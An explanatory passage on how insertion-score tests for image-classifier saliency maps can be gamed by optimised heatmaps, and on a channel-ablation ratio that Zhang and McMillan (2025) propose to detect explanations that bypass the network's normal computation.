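Even a test that suits its purpose can reward the wrong explanation if the tester looks only at the model's output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised heatmaps directly for the insertion score. On ImageNet photographs, these maps scored 0.729 for the VGG16 network and 0.849 for ResNet50, while existing methods scored at most 0.487 and 0.566. The maps were scattered fragments, and the same optimisation could make the networks classify a completely black image as almost any requested class.

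To find out whether the restored pixels worked through the network's normal computation, they looked for the internal channels that supported the original prediction. For each photograph, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

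ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on

Here ρ measures how much of the score remains, and is unrelated to FaithTrace's step fractions. The optimised maps kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. Existing methods with reasonably high insertion scores kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score, so the loss was specific to the channels behind the original prediction.

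The deletion test gave some warning of the problem, because the optimised maps scored worst of all the methods on ImageNet. Zhang and McMillan limited the problem by blocking optimisation steps that pushed the network's internal activations further from their values for the original photograph. The strictest version still scored higher on insertion than the existing methods, at 0.512 and 0.590, and its ρ fell to 0.360 and 0.422.

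Zhang and McMillan caution that ρ can rank methods but has no threshold for an acceptable explanation, and that switching channels off may put the network in an unnatural state. A tester could still apply the same check to a probability path by switching off the supporting channels and moving the input along the same direction again. If the class probability still rises almost as much, the path probably depends on internal features that contributed little to the original prediction.
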